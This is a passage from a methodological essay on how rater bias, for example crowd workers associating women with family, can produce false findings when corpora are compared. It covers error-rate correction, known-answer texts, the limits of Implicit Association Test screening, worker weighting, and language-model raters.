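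Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove a general version of this point for measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between social groups. Random error inflates measures based on average absolute differences, so even a model that is equally accurate for every group will appear more accurate for some groups than for others.

Researchers can measure carelessness separately by having annotators rate some unchanged texts twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, then judged some of the same pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Individual annotators' answers were highly stable, but different annotators agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Disagreement between annotators is therefore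 a poor measure of individual carelessness.

*Counter-GAP* uses such a baseline to correct for noise in language models. It measures how often a model's answers change between texts of different genders, then subtracts how often they change between texts of the same gender. For the careless but unbiased worker, this would correctly give 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But it understates a bias that makes a "yes" only somewhat more likely. If a worker answers "yes" with probability 0.27 to the woman's version of a text and 0.02 to the man's, and each answer is independent, the subtraction gives 0.0625, the square of the actual difference of 0.25. The signed average gives 0.25 and also shows the direction of the bias.

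Even signed scores are unreliable for individual workers unless each one rates many pairs. With 20 pairs per worker and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.09, which is larger than the bias of 0.08. Even if no worker were biased, their individual signed scores would differ from zero by 0.07 on average.

The researcher can still estimate how much workers differ by subtracting the variance that chance would produce, a step Lum and colleagues use as the starting point for their own correction. Here chance contributes 0.4² ÷ 20 = 0.008. If the workers' scores have a variance of 0.010, only 0.002 reflects real differences, so the standard deviation of their biases is about 0.045, not 0.10, and there may be few unusually biased workers to exclude. The average over all workers is much more precise than any one worker's score, and it determines V.

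Ghai and colleagues planned an experiment but did not report one. Rahmani and Yang (2021), in *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding*, proposed the same absolute score for workers who identify influential people and also left the experiment for future work. Ghai's thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), presents the method again. No published study appears to have tested whether the score identifies biased workers or whether excluding them improves a dataset.

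### Texts with known answers

Comparing swapped texts can show that ratings change with the cue, but to learn which rating is right, the researcher needs texts with known answers. For the family finding, the most informative texts carry a cue to the writer's gender and do not mention family, so every "yes" is a false positive. If raters answer "yes" to 12 percent of such texts by women and 2 percent of those by men, the researcher has directly measured a false-positive gap of 10 percentage points.

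Measuring rater bias takes more texts than the few test questions that researchers often use to catch inattentive workers. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that checks whether language models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point gap between false-positive rates of roughly 20 and 30 percent takes about 292 known negatives per group. The same kind of calculation gives about 100 per group for rates of 2 and 12 percent, because low rates vary less by chance.

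The known texts should also be as difficult as the real ones. If they were all like "I finally managed to make 40 pushups", raters would make almost no mistakes, and the measured gap would be close to zero however they rated the text about the huge dinner. A set of only difficult texts would exaggerate the gap. In one condition of Crayton's study, 67 percent of the claims the scorer flagged were really unsupported in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96 percent in a balanced sample. A random sample from the two corpora is safest for estimating error rates, while deliberately difficult texts help show what kinds of mistakes raters make.

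Researchers can also test the entire procedure on corpora built not to differ in the trait being rated. They could adapt Zhong and colleagues' artificial problems, in which each pair of corpora differed in a way relevant to the user's goal, such as sport versus art, and in an irrelevant way, such as English versus French. In the bias test, the irrelevant difference would be the writer's apparent gender, and both corpora would mention family equally often. Raters would then judge "mentions children or family", and any V clearly above zero would be a false finding.

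Such a test can also include the proposing model. If the model often suggests that the women write more about family when the two corpora mention family equally, it is probably relying on a stereotype. The researcher should also plant a real difference in something neutral, such as mentions of food, to check that the raters can find one, because V might otherwise be zero only because they were not reading the texts.

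However, texts written for a test may be clearer than real ones. A language model asked to describe a happy moment without relatives might write one that is too clear to misread, and the test would then understate the bias. Swapping cues in descriptions of real moments avoids this problem.

### Who supplies the right answers

Experts often decide which answers are right, but they may have the same associations as the crowd workers. Suppose experts label the 1,000 women's moments in the worked example, 800 of which do not mention family. Crowd workers wrongly see family in 96 of the 800, and the experts wrongly see it in 48 of those 96. Measured against the experts' labels, the workers appear to make only 48 false positives in 752 texts, a rate of 6.4 percent instead of 12. A correction based on these labels would put the women's true rate at 24.8 percent, the share that the experts labelled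 as family. If the experts made no mistakes with the men's moments, a false difference of 0.048 would remain.

Experts from the group concerned can help with some properties. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which studied emotions in tweets written in African American English, took its reference labels only from annotators who belonged to the group. But women may well share the common association between women and family, so asking women to label women's moments would not necessarily solve the problem.

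The writers of the texts are another possible source of reference labels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) used writers' own labels as the standard and found that annotators similar to the writer in age, gender and race matched those labels better than other annotators did. Writers know best what they felt and who was with them, so they are the best judges of whether a moment "describes time spent with family", but this knowledge makes them poor judges of whether it "mentions" family. Someone who remembers their sister at dinner may answer "yes" even though the text leaves her out.

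For a literal property, the researcher can avoid most of this by writing the text or by having experts mark the words that name a relative. The experts should work from text with the gender cues masked and should not see the workers' ratings. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the verdict of the language model whose accuracy they were checking. The paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the model's verdict.

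### Correcting the rates

Once researchers have measured the error rates, they can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the earlier formula for the observed rate, solved for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The formula requires raters who do better than guessing, meaning that their sensitivity exceeds their false-positive rate.

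Correcting each corpus with its own error rates removes the false finding. The correction gives (0.286 − 0.12) ÷ (0.95 − 0.12) = 0.20 for the women's moments and (0.206 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.20 for the men's, so the corrected difference is zero.

A researcher who mixed the known texts from both corpora would find a single false-positive rate of 7 percent. The corrected rates would then be 24.5 percent for women and 15.5 percent for men, a difference of 0.09, which is worse than no correction. With shared error rates, the formula divides V by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.88. That can only make V larger, so no shared rates could reduce it to zero.

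*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong with real data. One language model graded two others on biology questions with known correct answers.

| Estimate | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.048 | |
| Uncorrected grades | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
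| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |

The grader could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.09 for that model, compared with 0.38 for the other. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies every error. Using separate rates for each model avoided a precise but wrong estimate, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

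It is also unsafe to share error rates just because a test finds no significant difference between them. On mathematics questions, the grader's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet correcting both with the same error rates turned a true difference of 0.003 into an estimate of −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. A small study may fail to detect a difference in error rates that is large enough to distort the result.

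Crayton's scorer had a similar problem. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the prompt given to the language models. With only 48 responses per prompt, some of this spread could be chance. For one pair of prompts, the scorer's labels gave a difference of 11.3 percentage points in unsupported claims. Correcting with separate error rates for each prompt reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When a separate language model labelled all the compared responses, the difference was 7.0 points. Crayton recommends direct labelling over correction where feasible.

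Researchers therefore have to include uncertainty about the error rates in the final interval. Suppose raters in the worked example judge 1,000 texts from each corpus, and the researcher estimates the error rates from 100 known positives and 100 known negatives per corpus. The corrected difference would typically be zero, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.08. The correction removes the false finding but does not rule out a true difference of almost 0.08. With 400 known negatives per corpus, the interval would narrow to about ±0.06.

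Swapped texts can give a more precise answer. If raters also judged swapped copies of all 1,000 women's moments, the researcher could compare these with the men's moments. The difference would again be about zero, with an interval of about ±0.035. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, but the method would take another 1,000 ratings and a lot of editing, and it would remove only the bias from cues the researcher swapped.

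When there are very few known texts, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated a false-positive rate from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets any negative corrected rate to zero. This is reasonable for a single rate, but when a negative rate is compared with a positive one, it changes only the negative rate and so changes the difference between them.

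The same paper describes a practical way to calculate the interval. Its researchers estimated how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points, as judged by an automatic classifier. They drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the classifier's error rates to reflect the uncertainty in them, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. For the happy moments, a researcher would resample texts separately for each corpus, keeping all the ratings of a text together. Like any use of the formula, the method assumes that the error rates measured on the known texts also apply to the rest.

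### How large a bias would explain the result

Readers of a published V usually have no swapped texts or known answers. They can still calculate how large a false-positive gap would be needed to produce the result if there were no true difference. When sensitivity is the same in both corpora,

required gap = V ÷ (1 − true rate)

For V = 0.08 and a true rate of 20 percent, the required gap is 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Because the true rate is usually unknown, the next table gives the required gap at several possible rates for four of D5's findings.

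| Finding | V | Required gap if true rate is 5% | Required gap if true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's happy moments mention children or family more often | 0.08 | 8 points | 10 points |
| Trump's speeches on immigrants refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Obama's | 0.09 | 9 points | 11 points |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often | 0.16 | 17 points | 20 points |
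| Headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more often than those from 2019 | 0.21 | 22 points | 26 points |

The reader then has to judge whether such a gap is plausible. Bias could explain the legroom finding only if raters imagined complaints about legroom in at least one in six of the cheaper airline's reviews that contain none, which is hard to believe. The finding about presidents is easier to doubt. Many American workers would recognise Trump or Obama from a few sentences and already have a firm idea of what each thinks about immigrants. Whether a passage "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" can also depend on interpretation. Bias would need to produce a gap of about the same size to explain the family finding, but raters have weaker cues to the writer's gender and a more literal question to answer.

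A smaller gap can make a result inconclusive. With 1,000 texts per corpus, the interval for V in the worked example runs from 0.04 to 0.12. A false-positive gap of 5 points would contribute 0.04 to V, and subtracting that would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

Differences in sensitivity can contribute as well. If the true rate is the same in both corpora,

V = true rate × (sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B) + (1 − true rate) × (false-positive rate in A − false-positive rate in B)

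If 20 percent of texts truly have the property, a sensitivity gap alone would have to reach 40 points to produce a V of 0.08. Raters would then have to overlook plain mentions of family far more often in men's moments than in women's. Missed cases have a larger effect when most texts have the property.

Crayton uses a simpler check that does not require a guess at the true rate. It assumes that each group's observed rate could be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. For V = 0.08, the true difference could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.18. This range includes zero, so the result would fail the check. The 5-point margin is arbitrary, and Crayton presents it only as an illustration.

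Measured error rates make the calculation much more useful. Suppose raters wrongly see family in 5 percent of 400 moments by women and 2 percent of 400 moments by men, all known not to mention it. The gap is 3 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 5.5. If 20 percent of moments truly mention family, a 3-point gap would account for 0.024 of the 0.08 difference, and a 5.5-point gap for only 0.044. Subtracting 0.024 leaves about 0.056. With 1,000 rated texts per corpus, the interval for this corrected difference would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.10, allowing for uncertainty in both V and the gap, so rater bias would explain only part of the finding.

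## Selecting and training human raters

Researchers can also try to choose raters who do not rely on stereotypes, or train raters not to. A short test on the rating task itself would probably identify biased raters much better than an IAT would. Psychologists designed the IAT to measure associations like the one between women and family, but one person's score is a poor guide to how that person will rate texts.

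### How an IAT works

In an IAT on gender and family, a person uses two keys to sort names and words as they appear on a screen. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a standard form with seven blocks, which might look like this:

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | Men |
| 2 | Family | Career |
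| 3 and 4 | Women or family | Men or career |
| 5 | Men | Women |
| 6 and 7 | Men or family | Women or career |

Names and words alternate in the combined blocks, so a person might see "Julia", then "salary", then "Daniel", then "wedding". "Wedding" shares a key with "Julia" in blocks 3 and 4 and with "Daniel" in blocks 6 and 7. Researchers usually reverse the order of the two pairings for half of the participants, so that practice does not favour either one.

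The items have to be easy to sort, and items from different lists should not be related for any reason other than the association being tested. "Maternity" would be a bad choice for the family list because it refers to women, so people might sort it faster with women's names even if they didn't associate women with family in general.

The score, D, is the difference between the average response times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of all the times. Suppose a rater gives these eight responses, in milliseconds:

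| Pairing | Response times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Women share a key with family | 550, 650, 700, 900 | 700 |
| Men share a key with family | 600, 750, 850, 1,000 | 800 |

The standard deviation of all eight times is 156, so D = (800 − 700) ÷ 156 = 0.64. A real test has 60 trials for each pairing. Researchers calculate D once for blocks 3 and 6 and once for blocks 4 and 7, then average the two. If the second pair of blocks gave 0.40, this rater's final score would be 0.52. Researchers leave out responses slower than ten seconds, and they discard the whole test if more than a tenth of the responses took less than 300 milliseconds, because people who answer that fast so often are pressing keys without reading.

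Because the score is relative, a rater who strongly associates men with careers but doesn't associate women with family could also score 0.52, although only the association between women and family would matter for the happy moments.

### How much one score reveals

People who take the same IAT twice often get quite different scores. Across 58 studies, the correlation between the two averaged 0.50. At that correlation, about one in three people who score in the upper half the first time will score in the lower half the second time. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that a single IAT is too inaccurate to diagnose an individual but good enough for comparing groups or studying correlations. Averaging repeated tests makes the measure much more reliable. In one set of data, the average of eight tests taken over two years had a reliability of 0.89.

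Even a reliable score is useful for screening only if it predicts what people do. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports led by the test's inventor, Anthony Greenwald, found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgments or physical responses. For studies of race, the average was 0.236. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, put the average for race at 0.148. The two reviews differed mainly in which results they included. Greenwald's team included only results where they expected a relationship, while Oswald and colleagues also included a substantial minority where theory predicted none.

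*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered 217 reports and 36,071 people. When IAT scores and self-reports were used together to predict behaviour, their standardised coefficients were 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. The results varied greatly between studies. In a small group of studies with the most favourable methods, such as comparing behaviour towards two groups instead of measuring it towards one, the average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was 0.37.

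Defenders of the test argue that even small correlations can matter when many people make many decisions. Critics reply that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom" (Oswald and colleagues, quoted in Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, 2019). Both sides can be right, because a weak relationship can have a large total effect and still be nearly useless for deciding whom to hire.

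Researchers also probably don't need an IAT to find out about raters' associations. Gawronski (2019) argues that there is no evidence that people are unaware of the associations the test measures. In experiments by Hahn and colleagues, people predicted how their scores would compare across several IATs on different social groups, and their predictions typically correlated with their actual scores at about 0.65. Many visitors to the Project Implicit website are surprised by their results, but Gawronski attributes this partly to how the site labels scores. It may call a preference "strong" when the person would have called it slight, and neither label has an objective basis.

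People might still not notice when an association affects a particular judgment. Gawronski considers the evidence for this weak too, including his own 2003 experiment on ambiguous behaviour, in which the IAT and the questionnaire measured different things. So researchers may learn about as much from a direct question, such as whether women or men write more about family, as from an IAT. In Greenwald's meta-analysis, self-reports had a higher average correlation with behaviour (0.361) than IAT scores. Self-reports predicted behaviour less well on socially sensitive topics, but few raters would have much reason to hide what they think about women and family.

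Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in 2017 that the test reveals more about groups and settings than about individuals. They were trying to explain why individual scores change so much over time while the averages of large groups stay stable. They suggested that a person's surroundings bring some associations to mind more readily than others, and that surroundings are similar for everyone in a place. Connor and Evers think instead that the test measures a stable characteristic of each person, but with a lot of random error that averages out in a large group.

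The reliability of 0.89 for eight tests fits Connor and Evers's view, because the standard formula predicts this value if a reliability of 0.50 is due to random error: (8 × 0.50) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89. It does not settle the matter, since most people's surroundings probably changed little in those two years. On either view, a group's average is more trustworthy than one rater's score.

### Excluding workers, testing for a trend and describing the pool

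Excluding workers with high IAT scores is the worst use of the test, since it relies entirely on individual scores. Suppose workers' bias adds 0.08 to V on average, with a standard deviation of 0.045 between workers, and the correlation between IAT score and bias is 0.27, about the highest of the overall averages. Excluding the fifth of workers with the highest scores would reduce the average bias from 0.08 to 0.076, and excluding the top half would reduce it to 0.070. Even a perfectly reliable version of the test would raise the correlation only to about 0.38, and excluding the top half would then leave an average bias of 0.066. In each case, the researcher would turn away many careful workers for a small reduction in bias.

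It makes more sense to test whether V is higher among raters with higher scores, since errors in individual scores only make that trend harder to detect. If the true correlation were 0.14, a study would need about 400 raters for an 80 percent chance of finding it, or about 300 if each rater took the IAT twice. Each rater would also have to judge many texts, because with 50 from each corpus, the standard error of one rater's V is about 0.09, twice the standard deviation of the workers' biases in the example. Differences between swapped texts would be a better outcome than V because they do not include any real difference between the corpora.

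A trend would suggest, though not prove, that the raters' associations matter. Its absence would not rule out a stereotype that they all share.

Random error in the D scores flattens the trend, so using it to estimate what unbiased raters would have reported removes too little of the bias. Suppose the average D is 0.5, the overall V is 0.08, and V rises by 0.06 for each point of D. Extending the line to a D of zero gives a V of 0.05. With a reliability of 0.50, however, the real slope would be 0.12, and V at zero would be 0.02.

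Zero may not be the neutral point, and Greenwald and colleagues report a dispute about this. Blanton and others put the neutral point on race IATs at about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean that the test overestimates how many people prefer white people. A later analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 people put it almost exactly at zero. If Blanton's estimate were right and the standard deviation of D were 0.4, the neutral score would be 0.2, and the steeper line would give a V of 0.044. Different assumptions therefore give answers from 0.02 to 0.05, so this is not a safe way to correct a finding.

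The test is best suited to describing a pool of raters. If D has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 raters has a standard error of only 0.04. A researcher could report that the raters on the whole associated women with family, and compare them with a pool from another country. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* points out that workers' biases go unnoticed unless researchers look for them, and that people who reuse a dataset benefit from knowing which biases may have affected it. However, the average would not show how many happy moments the raters misread.

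Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used an IAT to describe a group in this way. They recruited 90 Dutch speakers on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and studied their attitudes to Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. Participants strongly associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, both on the IAT and when asked directly. The session took about 12 minutes, which would cost $2.40 per person at the rate Zhong and colleagues paid.

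Oldenhof and colleagues also asked participants at the beginning and end whether they used Straattaal, and 21 people gave inconsistent answers, perhaps because the words in the IAT had changed their idea of what Straattaal was. An IAT on women and family could likewise influence how raters read happy moments, and it would also reveal what the study is about, so raters should take it after they finish rating. Any direct questions about women and family should also wait until then.

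### Mixed pools

Recruiting a wider variety of raters cancels out their biases only if those biases run in opposite directions. Suppose a cue to a female writer makes women 20 percentage points more likely to see family where there is none, and makes men 30 points more likely to do so. In the worked example, a pool of women would then produce a false V of 0.064, a pool of men would produce 0.096, and an equal mix would produce 0.08. No mix would produce a lower false V than women alone.

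Many people from different backgrounds probably associate women with family. In *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, Hu and Strout (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to suggest stereotypes that a research team might overlook when collecting photographs. In the second version of their questionnaire, they told workers to avoid obvious stereotypes, and their first example was a woman cooking, cleaning or teaching. A diverse pool of raters is unlikely to be free of a stereotype that researchers consider this obvious, but it could help them discover less familiar ones before a study begins.

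Hiring experts instead of crowd workers may not reduce bias. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier research in which both groups showed similar biases when labelling hate speech. It also cites a study in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. A balanced pool of raters would make such labels depend less on who signed up, but it would not show researchers which group was right.

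Mixed pools are more promising for political texts. Democrats might read hostility towards immigrants into an ambiguous passage by Trump, while Republicans might overlook it in a clearly hostile one. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju suggest balancing workers with different opinions for such tasks. They designed a study in which workers label statements on ten controversial topics as biased or neutral, then give their own opinion on each topic. They expected workers to call a statement neutral more often if they agreed with it.

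Balancing the pool will not fully cancel opposite biases that differ in size. The researcher should therefore report V for each group as well as the average. For the finding about Trump's and Obama's speeches, an average of 0.09 would be much more convincing if Democrats and Republicans each produced about 0.09 than if they produced 0.17 and 0.01.

Raters from the same broad group can still differ in their beliefs enough to affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's ratings of toxic language with their stated beliefs. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A questionnaire was enough to find this pattern, without an IAT.

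### Reminders and asking what others would say

In 2019, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju tested two simple ways to reduce bias among workers labeling statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. They asked some workers to label each statement as they thought most other workers would, a method called social projection. They reminded others that the topics were controversial and that their own opinions could affect their judgment. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that both methods can reduce bias, and *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports that social projection made the labels more consistent.

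Social projection makes sense for controversial topics. Someone with strong views on abortion probably knows that many people disagree, and may give a more moderate answer after thinking about them. But most people might assume that a woman's huge dinner was for her family. A careful worker who considers what others would say may then change a correct "no" to "likely yes", which would make the labels more consistent but less accurate.

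A reminder that warns raters about bias concerning women and family would reveal the hypothesis and could bring the stereotype to mind. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that drawing annotators' attention to a writer's group can sometimes encourage their implicit biases. A general reminder to judge only what the text says, whoever wrote it, avoids this problem, although the 2019 experiment tested a more specific reminder on a different task.

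### Telling raters about the writer

In one experiment, giving raters more information about the writer's group appeared to help. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how people judge tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Some of its ordinary expressions sound offensive to outsiders. A classifier trained on one set of crowd workers' labels marked 46 percent of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English.

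Sap and colleagues then had Mechanical Turk workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the writer's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet could be offensive to anyone, with "no" counting as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.44 in each of the other two conditions. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5 percent to 33.1 percent when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they were encouraged to think about race.

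A change of 0.11 is larger than the whole family finding, so instructions can matter. The study had no correct labels for comparison, so it is harder to judge whether the new answers were more accurate. Some workers may have just wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues note. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and speakers of the dialect might have responded differently.

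This remedy would not suit the happy moments. Dialect can change what a tweet's words mean, and so whether the tweet is offensive, but a writer's gender does not change whether a text mentions a relative. Telling raters that a woman wrote the text about the huge dinner would give them no useful information, and labeling every text by gender would add a group cue to those that lacked one.

### Bias training

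van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Robots a Voice*, gave bias training to people who were about to rate pictures of robots. In their main study, participants had associated robots that looked female with words such as "cute" and "playful", and robots that looked male with words such as "assertive" and "intelligent". The researchers wanted to know whether training would weaken these links.

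The training began with an "adapted IAT". Participants saw a word such as "gentle" or "dynamic" above pictures of a man and a woman and chose the person it fitted better. After 30 choices, they saw a summary of their biases. They then read extracts from a White House fact sheet on implicit bias and answered eight questions about it, getting six right on average. The test recorded which picture people chose, not how quickly they sorted items, so its results are not comparable with ordinary IAT scores.

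van Rijn and colleagues found no significant change in participants' biases on this test after the training. They also measured its effect on ratings, though only indirectly. In a new experiment, 202 trained participants rated the robots on 40 attributes. The researchers calculated how strongly each attribute was associated with every other, and compared the results with those of 298 untrained participants. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.91, from which they concluded that training had not substantially changed people's answers.

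That figure does not rule out an effect on stereotypes. If training had halved every association, including the one between "female" and "cute", the two sets would still have correlated perfectly, because the pattern would be the same. A better test would compare the size of the association between "female" and "cute" in the two groups. Similarly, a study of happy moments could compare how much the same swapped cues affect trained and untrained raters.

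Trained participants took about 21 minutes to complete the rating experiment, compared with 13.5 for untrained ones. At $12 an hour, the extra time would cost about $1.50 per rater. That is affordable, but there is little reason to spend the time on a fact sheet when raters could practice with difficult texts instead.

### Testing workers on the task itself

Many researchers already make workers pass a test before they start. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, used a trial task with immediate feedback and kept workers who got at least half of it right. Zhong and colleagues tested workers on their instructions. Their test could also include texts that hint that the writer is a woman but do not mention family.

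In the worked example, a rater who relies on the stereotype wrongly sees family in 27 percent of such texts. If the researcher included eight of them in the test and allowed one mistake, only 32 percent of these raters would pass, compared with 99 percent of raters who make the same mistake 2 percent of the time. This would separate the two groups far better than an IAT could. The researcher should mix the eight texts with men's moments and real mentions of family, so that raters can't pass by always answering "no".

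The calculation assumes that a worker's mistakes on different texts are independent and that some workers are more careful than others. If every worker had the same 27 percent error rate, about a third would pass by luck, and they would be just as biased as those who failed. In that case, feedback might help by teaching workers not to guess who was at the dinner. Researchers could explain that the text names no relatives, without mentioning gender. They would need to check the benefit on new texts, since workers may only remember the answers to the old ones.

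### Weighting workers by agreement

After collecting ratings, many researchers give some workers' ratings more weight than others'. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes the usual assumptions that most workers are reliable and that a worker who mostly agrees with the majority is more likely to be reliable. When most workers share a bias, weights based on these assumptions favor the biased workers.

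Suppose ten workers each rate 100 women's moments and 100 men's. Twelve of the women's moments seem to be about family but do not mention it. Seven workers wrongly label all twelve as being about family, and the other three label them correctly. On the remaining 188 moments, each worker agrees with the majority 96 percent of the time. Over all 200 moments, the seven misled workers agree with the majority about 96 percent of the time and the three careful ones about 90 percent, so the careful workers appear less reliable.

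A plain average of the ten workers' answers would add 0.084 to V, because seven-tenths of the answers to those twelve texts are wrong. A common method weights each worker by the logarithm of their estimated odds of being right. The misled workers get a weight of about 3.2 and the careful ones about 2.2, which raises the false difference to 0.093. If the researcher instead drops the three workers who agree least with the rest, the false difference rises to 0.12, because only those three read the texts correctly.

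Some models account for biases that groups of workers share. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds a term for each demographic group, which also provides an initial estimate of a new worker's bias. In its experiments, the model estimated these group biases accurately. But it can detect a bias only when groups answer differently. If women and men are equally likely to see family in the text about the dress and the dinner, the model can't detect the mistake from their answers.

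Weighting workers by their accuracy on texts with known answers avoids this weakness, provided some of those texts trigger the stereotype. If the researcher had correctly labelled the twelve misleading moments in advance, the three careful workers would have scored 96 percent and the other seven about 90 percent. The same weighting method would then have favoured the careful workers, but because seven of the ten workers were misled, it would only have reduced the false difference from 0.084 to about 0.074.

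## Using language models as raters

Researchers can have a language model rate the texts instead of crowd workers, which is faster and much cheaper. But language models learn from text people wrote, and some also learn from people's ratings, so they can pick up the same stereotypes.

### A model trained on crowd ratings

D5's automatic filter is a rater of this kind. To build it, Zhong and colleagues collected 3,138 averaged crowd ratings, each for one text and one property, and fine-tuned the language model Flan-T5 to predict them. The filter estimates a validity score for every proposal, and the system discards any proposal whose estimated p-value is above 0.001. On the artificial problems with planted differences, the filter raised GPT-4's success rate from 8 to 27 percent.

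Training a model on crowd workers' ratings rewards it for matching the crowd, even where the crowd is wrong. If workers were more likely to judge that a huge dinner involved family when a woman had cooked it, a model that copied them would score better than one that interpreted the text correctly. Zhong and colleagues never applied the filter to a problem whose ratings it had trained on, so it could not have memorised workers' answers about the happy moments. It could still have learned a general habit of this kind from other problems, one of which compares student reviews of female and male lecturers. Flan-T5 may also have learned stereotypes before fine-tuning.

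The filter ranked the 13 accepted findings much as the crowd did, with a rank correlation of 0.71. With so few findings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9. The filter also scored every finding higher than the crowd did, averaging 0.29 against the crowd's 0.12.

| Finding | V from the filter | V from crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Women's happy moments mention children or family more often | 0.11 | 0.08 |
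| Headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more often | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Reviews of the low-price airline mention a lack of legroom more often | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| One group of poems uses vivid imagery and metaphors more often | 0.45 | 0.09 |

This doesn't prove that the filter exaggerates. Zhong and colleagues chose the findings partly because the filter's scores suggested a small p-value, and scores chosen for being high tend to be too high. The filter also rated texts from the exploration half, where the proposing model had found the differences, while people rated texts from the validation half. The close match for the family finding doesn't rule out bias, because the filter and people would also agree if they shared a stereotype.

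### How newer systems check hypotheses

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a language model instead of crowd workers as the rater. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model marks each document 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. A hypothesis counts as valid if the property is more common in the predicted set by over one percentage point. If the true rate is 20 percent in both sets, a false hypothesis would pass if the rater's false-positive rate were just over 1.25 points higher on the predicted set. Even with an unbiased rater, at the same 20 percent rate and with 1,000 documents in each set, a false hypothesis would pass by chance about 29 percent of the time.

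The prompt tells the model to answer "no" when unsure, which should reduce false positives. But it also tells the model to "consider both explicit and implicit manifestations of the property". For the happy moments, that would encourage the model to infer a family from a huge dinner.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has stronger safeguards. It compares texts from two language models, and its rater sees a hypothesis and one new text without being told which model wrote the text. The paper also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. However, the rater uses the hypothesis to score how likely it is that a particular model wrote the text, rather than whether the text has the property the hypothesis describes. A researcher who copied this design for the happy moments would tell the rater that women mention family more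 and ask how likely it is that a woman wrote the text. The word "dress" could then raise the score of a text that mentions no relatives.

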